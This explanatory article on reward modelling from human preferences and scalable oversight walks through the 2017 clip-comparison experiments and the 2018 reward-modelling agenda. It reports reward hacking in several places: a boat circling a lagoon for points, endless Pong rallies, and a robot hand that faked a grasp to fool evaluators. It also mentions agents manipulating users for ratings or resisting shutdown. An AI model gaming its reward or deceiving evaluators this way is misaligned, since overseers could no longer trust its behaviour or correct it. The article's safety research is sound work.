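# Reward modelling from human preferences and scalable oversight as routes to aligned agents

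## Why some objectives have to be learned from people

Reward modelling is a method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system learns to act in ways the model predicts people will judge favourably. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. Developers of language models call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

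Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems well when human judgement is scarce or weaker than the system's. Reward modelling and scalable oversight both belong to alignment research, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) framed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as the question of how to create agents that act as their users intend.

### Reinforcement learning

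Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example, and a simplified version is enough to illustrate the parts. The robot is the agent and the office is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as driving forward or switching on the vacuum. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each available action.

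The reward function gives each step a number. Suppose that the robot gets 1 for every patch of dirt it vacuums up and 0 for everything else. The sum over a whole run is the return, and designers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, cleaning a patch immediately adds 1 to the return, while cleaning it three steps later adds about 0.73, so a robot that delays gets a lower return.

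Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random, and some runs pick up more dirt than others. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high returns more probable, runs the robot again, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Nobody shows the robot how to clean, so reinforcement learning can find solutions that its designers would never have thought of. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. But the reward is also the only information about the goal that training uses. If the robot can get more reward by spilling dirt and vacuuming it up again, training pushes the policy towards spilling dirt.

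### When the written reward is wrong

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known real case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

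The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the points were a flawed reward. DeepMind (2020) explained them as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. If Φ is any function of the agent's state, a designer can add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step without changing which policy is best, because over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. The points for hitting targets in CoastRunners did not have this form. The agent could collect them again on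 each lap of the lagoon, so going in circles became the optimal policy.

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for using bleach. In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach a cleaner uses is a fair guide to the amount of cleaning done, but the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was correlated with cleaning over the behaviour the designer had seen, and optimisation searches for behaviour outside that range.

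Careless design is partly to blame for the boat's failure, since a reward for finishing the race would have been easy to write. But Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have common causes that care alone does not remove. A cleaning robot sees only part of the office, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. Many goals also involve abstract concepts that have no definition in terms of sensor readings. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and nobody knows how to write that function, although almost anyone can tell whether the egg came out well.

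### Four ways to convey a goal

Writing a formula requires the most work from a person in advance. They have to define success in quantities a machine can measure and foresee every way of collecting the reward without doing the job. Once it is written, the formula can grade millions of attempts with almost no further effort.

A person can instead demonstrate the task. The system can then copy the demonstrations directly (imitation learning), or infer a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal and train on that (inverse reinforcement learning). Clark and Amodei suggested demonstrations as one remedy for the boat, since nearly all human players try to finish the course. But somebody has to be able to do the task, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people can hardly steer robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human's. Leike and colleagues added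 that the demonstrator must already know which early actions in a long sequence lead to a good outcome, and that an agent following such guidance does not usually end up far better than its teacher.

Scoring removes that requirement. The person watches an attempt and gives it a mark, so they only need to recognise good work. But they have to keep their scale steady, so that a 70 in the morning means the same as a 70 in the afternoon. Comparing requires less still, because the person only has to say which of two attempts is better. A comparison also conveys less information, since it has two possible answers and a mark out of 100 has about a hundred. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested this trade-off on a variety of tasks and found that individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. When the comparisons had little enough noise, estimates based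 on them were more accurate despite the lost detail. Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips, similarly reported that people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Another weakness of demonstrations is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, however skilled the demonstrator is. Suppose a person always steers the robot down a corridor to its charging dock by the shortest path. A reward of 1 for reaching the dock would explain this, as would a reward of 100, or one that rises steadily as the robot gets nearer. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, because every policy would then be equally good. More trips to the dock would not show which reward was intended. Andrew Ng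 and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and proposed choosing, among all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward is used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even with an infinite amount of data. Demonstrations by an optimal expert are among the most ambiguous sources. This need not matter if the reward is used only to find an optimal policy in the same environment, provided that the expert's behaviour reveals every optimal action (a condition that rules out the all-zero reward unless the expert is indifferent). It matters when the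 environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any expected value in situations where the new environment responds differently from the old one. For example, a robot that learned its reward on dry floors could have an arbitrary reward on wet floors.

These results take the demonstrator to be optimal, or to err in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described a person by a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p, which stands for whatever mixture of reasoning and bias turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and quite different pairs can produce it:

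- a flawless planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with the opposite reward;
- a planner that ignores rewards and produces this behaviour regardless, with a reward of zero.

Since all of these pairs predict the same actions, watching the person for longer cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the usual solution, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. Degenerate pairs like the ones above are among the simplest available, and the pair that most people would find reasonable has a counterpart of similar complexity with the reward reversed. Inferring the reward therefore requires some assumption, from outside the data, about how people go wrong.

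Comparisons do better, at least on paper. The standard model says that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where G is the return under the person's true reward function and β measures how reliable the person is. With β at 1, a difference of 1 in return means that the person picks the better option 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals how much better one option is than another. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws the consequence: with unlimited data, comparisons fix the difference in return between any two courses of behaviour and so determine the optimal policy, even though more than one reward function may still fit.

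Skalse and colleagues noted that a person who never made mistakes would be less informative than one who sometimes did. If someone always ranks A above B and B above C, their rankings don't show whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, and an agent needs that information to choose between actions with uncertain results. If the same person instead chose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 88 percent of the time, the gap in value between B and C would be twice the gap between A and B, so B for certain would be the better choice.

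All of this assumes that people make errors in the way the formula describes, and that they see everything that happened. The first is an assumption about human rationality of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said no data could supply. The second can fail, since someone who cannot look under the rug may well prefer the robot that swept the dirt there. A firmer, practical argument for comparisons is that people can make them for tasks they could neither perform nor define.

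### Three kinds of training signal

Even a comparison requires a person who can tell which of two results is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal could come from. A program can determine who won a game such as Go. A person can judge whether a car is driving "well", but no program can. Neither a program nor one person can judge the design of a transit system, because one person cannot take in enough of the relevant detail to produce a good design or evaluate somebody else's.

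The transit system could eventually be judged by its results, as an economic policy can be judged by several years of economic growth, but an agent that needs thousands of trials cannot wait years for each. In practice, people use a short-term substitute, and Goodhart's law applies again. The 2018 paper's example is user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and a reasonable guide to long-term benefit until an agent trains to maximise it. The agent may then maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning does not easily solve this problem. It would need a model of human thought good enough to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits, and nobody can observe those preferences to check the model.

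### Two meanings of scalable oversight

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as a problem for designers who can judge an agent's work but cannot do so often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside mobile phones. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything is a good check, but the robot cannot ask about every item. The ideal measure might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody will spend that long on every training example. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their true reward only a small fraction of the time and have to learn signs of it that are easier to observe for the rest.

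*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the same term for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More human time may not help in this case, because a supervisor can study an answer at length and still misjudge it. A reward model trained on mistaken judgements would repeat the mistakes in large numbers.

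Both meanings are still in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour under the same heading. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give both definitions and expect volume to cause trouble first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code, and human review could fall behind long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand.

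Human feedback is scarce, and the agents in the 2017 work on comparisons learned from feedback on less than 1 percent of their interactions with the environment. Two proposals from 2018 address cases where the supervisor is less capable than the system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then trains on the answers. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people judge the next, more capable agent with help from agents they have already trained by reward modelling.

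## The 2017 experiment: learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than a person has time to give. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games in 2017, each agent took 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The researchers therefore asked people to compare only a small sample of short clips, and used the reward model to score the rest of the play.

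The reward model, which the researchers called a "reward predictor", was a neural network that gave each step a number based on what the agent observed and did. In the Atari games, its input was the last four screen images. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure results.

### Three processes running in parallel

The policy and the reward model train at the same time, through three processes:

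1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning, which is training on examples with known answers, adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

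The processes run in parallel, so the policy keeps training on the current reward model while people compare clips. Each update to the reward model changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient methods, a family of learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person saw two clips side by side and gave one of four answers: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. They received a short description of the task, and those working on Atari first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. Without this rule,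 many comparisons would have been hard to interpret, because the two clips almost never started from the same situation.

The researchers collected many of the comparisons early. A quarter of those for the robotics tasks, and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game, used clips of an untrained policy acting at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell steadily, to about half its initial level after 5 million frames of an Atari game. The early comparisons gave the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones corrected the reward model as the agent reached new situations.

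An environment can also reveal the goal by accident. If a run ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn from this alone that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings, covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch, and hid the speedometer in the racing game Enduro, so that the agent had only human feedback to guide it.

### From comparisons to rewards

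Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and P₂, the probability for clip 2, is 1 − P₁. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. It is the standard model of human choice described earlier, with the reliability β set to 1 and no discounting within the clip. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

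Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. The values are swapped if the person chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

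Suppose the model's rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives the first clip a 0.731 probability of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. If the person chooses the first clip, the comparison adds −log 0.708 = 0.35 to the loss. If they choose the second, it adds −log 0.292 = 1.23, and training pushes the two sums closer together or reverses their order.

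The allowance for random answers matters most when one clip is clearly better. If the predicted rewards sum to 11 for one clip and 1 for the other, the plain formula puts the chance of a person choosing the worse clip at about 1 in 22,000. One mistaken answer would add 10 to the loss, and training would distort the reward model to fit it. Assuming that 10 percent of answers are random keeps the worse clip's probability at 0.05 or higher, so no answer can add more than about 3.

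Since the formula depends only on the difference between the sums, comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward. If the reward for every step rises by 5, each 25-step clip gains 125. Sums of 2 and 1 become 127 and 126, and the prediction is still 0.731. This holds only if the clips are equally long. With 25 steps against 20, one sum would rise by 125 and the other by 100. Two reward models that differ by a constant therefore fit the data equally well, but they can affect an agent differently. An agent that can end its run early would prolong the run if every step earned a positive constant, and cut it short if every step earned a negative one.

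Christiano and colleagues shifted the model's rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robotics tasks and 0.05 for Atari. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it affects how well a learning algorithm works with given settings.

### Choosing what to ask

A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning anything that carries over to new clips. The researchers therefore held back about 37 percent of the comparisons, and constrained the network more tightly whenever it predicted them much less accurately than the training data. They also trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and gave the policy the average of their normalised rewards.

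The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, computed each model's prediction for each pair, and selected the pairs whose three predictions had the greatest variance. For example, if the models put the probability that the left clip is better at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is high and the program is likely to select the pair. It passes over a pair if all three models predict that the clips are about equally good, with a probability of 0.5, because the variance is then zero.

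Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They wrote that the program would ideally ask the question whose answer it expected to be most valuable. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways people can guide such agents, still listed the choice of questions as an important research challenge.

### Results on tasks with a known reward

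The researchers began with tasks that already had a reward function so that they could measure success. They compared training on human feedback with training on the true reward and with training on synthetic labels, for which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots that had to run, hop, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight, although its progress was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before success, so the policy received its signal sooner. In the conference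 version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues added that differences in reward scale, or in the settings that encourage exploration, might also explain the result.

On Ant, a robot with several legs, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The researchers told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only to break ties. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful, so some of the gain came from the researchers' choice of instructions. The other robotics tasks had similar rules (for Hopper, movement to the right came first and height broke ties), so these experiments mostly tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that somebody had already put into words.

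The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and the irregular pace of their work could explain the difference. Agents trained on synthetic labels did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, reached nearly the same level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached that level on SpaceInvaders and Breakout.

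Human feedback did best on the game Enduro. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent trying actions at random rarely manages, so it learns little from the score. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their comparisons outperformed the same learning algorithm trained on the game score, so human feedback made up for that algorithm's poor exploration. The agent did only about as well as DQN, another algorithm trained on the score, had done in published results.

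On Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. With synthetic labels, the algorithm eventually learned the game. The researchers thought that short clips of Qbert might be confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system had failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". That sounds harsher than the paper, but the paper's Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels, came from synthetic labels.

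Each human result on these 15 tasks comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels and the true reward are averages of five runs in robotics and three in Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs with the same settings, so the wins on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert are weaker evidence than the averages. One author labelled two robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm labelled the other six robotics tasks.

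### New behaviours

The researchers then turned to goals without a reward function. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

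OpenAI's researchers also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand, which took them two hours, longer than the comparisons took. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grew with its height, with smaller terms for its other movements. It produced a backflip, but they thought it was much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues taught two further behaviours in the same way. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours and for the backflip, and judged the results by watching videos. These results show that people who know the system well can teach it something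 new, but the experiment did not test whether a contractor could have taught the backflip.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues next removed or changed one part of the method at a time. They used synthetic labels throughout, so they tested the algorithm only with a judge who never makes a mistake.

The most important result came from collecting all the feedback at the start. On Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The clips came from an untrained policy, which loses many points and rarely wins one, so the reward model probably learned that missing the ball is bad but learned little about scoring. Leike, Martic and Legg described the rallies as reward hacking. Once feedback stops, the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate.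 Where it overestimates the reward, training pushes the policy towards the overrated behaviour.

Online feedback corrects such errors, because clips of the endless rallies would come up for comparison and the judge would prefer clips in which the agent scored. The rallies arose because the reward model's training clips covered only some of the possible behaviour, so it learned only part of the goal. Human error did not cause them, since the judge in these tests was perfect.

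Shortening the clips to a single moment also hurt performance in the robotics tasks, and the researchers would have needed far more comparisons to make up for it. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, and beyond a certain length the time they took rose roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length for which this held, so that people spent little of their time working out what was happening.

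Another test replaced comparisons with exact scores, training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, despite carrying less information. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. In Atari, where they had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Choosing questions by disagreement also had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

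### Costs

An Atari experiment used a rented machine with one graphics processor for about a day, which cost about $25. The 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing cost nearly as much as the feedback, Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns. These figures apply to tasks that almost anyone can judge after a few minutes' practice. Comparisons that required a doctor or an engineer would each cost many times more.

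Christiano and colleagues write in the paper that people had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, but they put the share at about 0.1 percent in the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the conference where they presented the work. As a rough check, the Atari settings give 5,500 pairs of clips with 25 steps each, or 275,000 steps, which is 0.55 percent of 50 million steps.

### What was new

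Researchers had been training agents from preferences for years. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviewed these methods, presenting them as a way to avoid relying on the prior knowledge that designing a reward function requires. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and others.

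In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train swarms of robots, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward each robot should get. Their agent demonstrated a complete run, and an expert ranked it against the best run so far. A program then updated its estimate of what the expert valued and searched for a promising policy to show next. The program described each run by the share of time spent in various situations and gave each situation a weight. A run that spent 60 percent of its time in a situation with weight 1 and 40 percent in one with weight −1 would have a value of 0.2.

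Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two small simulations, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a cancer patient over 12 months. A program stood in for the expert, and the method matched the performance of inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks after 15 rankings. They noted that an expert might like or dislike a run because of one fragment, and proposed learning preferences about fragments as future work.

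Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already used comparisons of short clips in their 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They chose many of their questions by looking for disagreement between candidate policies. On the hill-climbing car task, more than 500 random questions were needed to match 50 chosen by their best rule. But both clips in a pair had to start from the same state, which is easy to arrange only in a simulator. They also assumed that the expert had a particular policy in mind and preferred whichever clip came closer to it. In their experiments, a program gave all the answers.

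The 2017 work removed several of these restrictions. The clips could start anywhere, the reward model was a neural network that could learn from raw screen images, and most of the judges had no special knowledge. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, used policies with between 12 and 100 adjustable parameters and described their behaviour with features chosen by hand. Short clips also made it practical to collect more feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and his co-authors, using less than ten times as much human time.

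### What the method assumes

The loss function treats all the answers as if they came from one person with one stable reward function, who makes random mistakes at a fixed rate. But several contractors could work on the same run, and they may sometimes have disagreed about what counted as good play. The reward model cannot represent such differences of opinion, so it learns a compromise between them.

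An earlier method, described in *Programming by Feedback* (2014), was more flexible about mistakes. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues assumed that a user answers correctly when the difference in value between two demonstrations exceeds some threshold, and becomes less reliable as the difference shrinks below it. When the difference is half the threshold, the user is right 75 percent of the time. The researchers let the threshold vary between answers, partly so that one large mistake could not rule out the correct reward. They also expected this to help when the user's preferences changed or several users took turns, although the method still estimated a single set of values for everyone.

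The goal also has to be visible in a clip of a second or two. The robotics benchmarks normally penalise large forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because nobody can see the forces in a video. Their reward model scores each moment without using what came before, so it could not learn a rule such as "visit each room once", where the value of entering a room depends on where the robot has already been. The researchers suggested that a network with memory could handle such goals, though the people comparing clips would then also need to see more of the run.

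People comparing short clips only have to recognise that something good or bad is happening. They don't have to judge long-term strategy, because the agent learns through reinforcement learning which earlier actions lead to those outcomes. OpenAI reported that agents trained on human feedback learned the value of oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest and came to anticipate rewards in Pong.

The method depends most on a person who can tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI wrote that the algorithm's performance is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. It described a robot hand that moved between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because evaluators would have made the same mistake in each. The researchers added thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier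 to judge.

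## The 2018 reward-modelling agenda: assumptions, obstacles and proposed remedies

In the 2017 experiments, agents learned to play simple games and control simulated robots. In a 2018 research agenda, Leike and colleagues asked what it would take to use the same method for answering emails, writing software or running a business. These tasks have no built-in score, so the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. Leike and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the method, five obstacles to extending it and ten possible remedies.

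### What counts as an aligned agent

Leike and colleagues considered an agent that acts step by step in an environment and can communicate with a user. They left the form of communication open, so the user might give demonstrations, scores, comparisons or a written objective. A solution to the agent alignment problem is a policy that produces behaviour matching the user's intentions. The right policy therefore depends on the user as well as the environment. In the same kitchen, one user may want a robot to clear the table and another to lay it for dinner.

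The difficulty of the problem depends on the task and on the agent. A robot arm can do fewer things than a program with a web browser, and an agent choosing someone's music has fewer chances to do damage than one cleaning their room. A more capable agent is more likely to find surprising ways to misbehave, but it may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations.

### Learning what to achieve and how to achieve it

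In reward modelling, the reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and the policy learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. This division spares the user the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. For example, a user can see that a cake has sunk without knowing whether the oven, the flour or the mixing was at fault.

TAMER and COACH are two families of algorithms that train an agent on a person's feedback about individual actions, and the agent looks only one step ahead. Leike and colleagues thought such short-sighted agents might be safer, since harmful plans may yield reward only after several steps. But the agents would also perform worse, because the user would have to know the long-term value of each action.

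The split also lets developers plug in better learning algorithms as they become available. When an agent misbehaves, they can check whether the reward model overrated the bad behaviour or the policy failed to follow a good reward model.

Leike and colleagues wanted a solution that was scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method keeps working as agents improve, even when they outperform people in many areas. An economical method produces aligned agents that cost no more and perform no worse than others, so nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) later divided the economic requirement into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system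 could do the work that people want from advanced AI.

Leike and colleagues used "pragmatic" to mean that the method should produce alignment in practice without solving every safety problem, just as physicists understand enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other fundamental forces. They asked only for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. This is a modest standard, since a much more capable system could meet it and still be more dangerous than its predecessor.

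### Learning intentions accurately enough

The agenda assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argued that this is plausible because most people learn what others want. Neural networks with enough labelled examples have also learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some intentions may have no simple definition, in which case a system would have to learn them.

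The comparison with cats and dogs is imperfect because nobody normally chooses photographs to make a classifier fail, whereas reinforcement learning tends to find a reward model's mistakes, as the endless rallies in Pong showed. A reward model that is right about 99 clips in 100 could still produce a bad agent if the policy finds the behaviour it misjudges and repeats it.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to an input can make them produce wrong outputs. They considered these problems relevant to the assumption but not contradictory to it.

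Interpreting the feedback is also difficult. People who give rewards directly often reward signs of progress, and their rewards depend on how well the agent is currently doing. They may praise a clumsy attempt from a beginner but not the same attempt once the agent has improved. An algorithm could learn to allow for such habits, but it would have to learn this from feedback that it must also interpret. Leike and colleagues suggested starting with well-established forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using them to teach the system to understand other forms.

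### Judging results instead of producing them

The agenda also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The researchers who taught the robot to backflip, for example, could recognise a good backflip but would have struggled to control the robot's joints themselves. Where the assumption holds, people can train agents to do tasks that the people cannot do themselves.

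Leike and colleagues drew an analogy with computer science to support the assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. One well-known problem is to find a round trip on a road map that visits every city exactly once. With known methods, the time needed to find such a trip can grow exponentially with the number of cities, while checking a proposed trip only requires following it and ticking off the cities. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for finding solutions to problems of this kind (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). This supports the assumption for problems with a precise test of success, but nobody has shown that it also holds for judging an essay or an economic policy.

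Leike and colleagues noted that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. If an agent reports that a map has no such round trip, the user may have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. The researchers argued that the assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

When a map has a round trip, the agent can prove it by showing the trip. But nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a map has no round trip, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Explanations in ordinary language can also be convincing but wrong.

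Judging the result of a task can also be too hard, even when it is easier than doing the task. The researchers' examples include machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take a long time to appear. They proposed recursive reward modelling for such tasks.

### Why a perfect reward function exists but may be impossible to learn

Leike and colleagues hoped that a good reward model would deal with a whole class of safety problems at once. An agent might resist attempts to switch it off, cause damage on the way to its goal, cheat when nobody is watching, or create other agents that are not aligned. Since users can recognise all of this as unwanted, the reward model could learn to penalise it. To show that a suitable reward function exists, the researchers gave a short proof:

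1. A history is the sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all these problems.
2. Suppose that H is not empty, which means that aligned behaviour is possible.
3. Define a reward function that checks the history every few steps and gives the agent a reward if, and only if, the history belongs to H.
4. The agent gets the most reward by keeping its history in H, so every optimal policy for this reward function produces aligned behaviour with probability 1.

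In a stochastic environment, step 2 has to be slightly stronger, because some policy must be able to stay in H whatever happens.

The proof establishes that a reward function can describe aligned behaviour. It does not help anyone find that function, because step 3 assumes that H, the complete list of acceptable histories, is already known. The same reasoning would prove that some reward function leads only to excellent novels, since an agent could be rewarded for writing any novel in the set of excellent ones. That leaves the original problem of deciding which novels belong in the set.

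Leike and colleagues listed further conditions for this to work in practice. The reward model must be large enough to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalise correctly to histories that nobody has judged. The agent's behaviour must then come close enough to H. A learned function that is wrong about only a few histories may still fail, because it could give those histories the highest rewards.

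### Five obstacles

With unlimited feedback of the right kind, a reward model could store the correct reward for every situation in a table. In practice, feedback covers only a tiny fraction of situations, so the amount needed depends on how well the model generalises. Leike and colleagues thought learning from limited feedback might become easier as agents improve. An agent that already understands fairness, cooperation and other people's beliefs could learn a user's wishes in terms of those concepts. But if neural networks generalise very differently from people, even a lot of feedback may not be enough.

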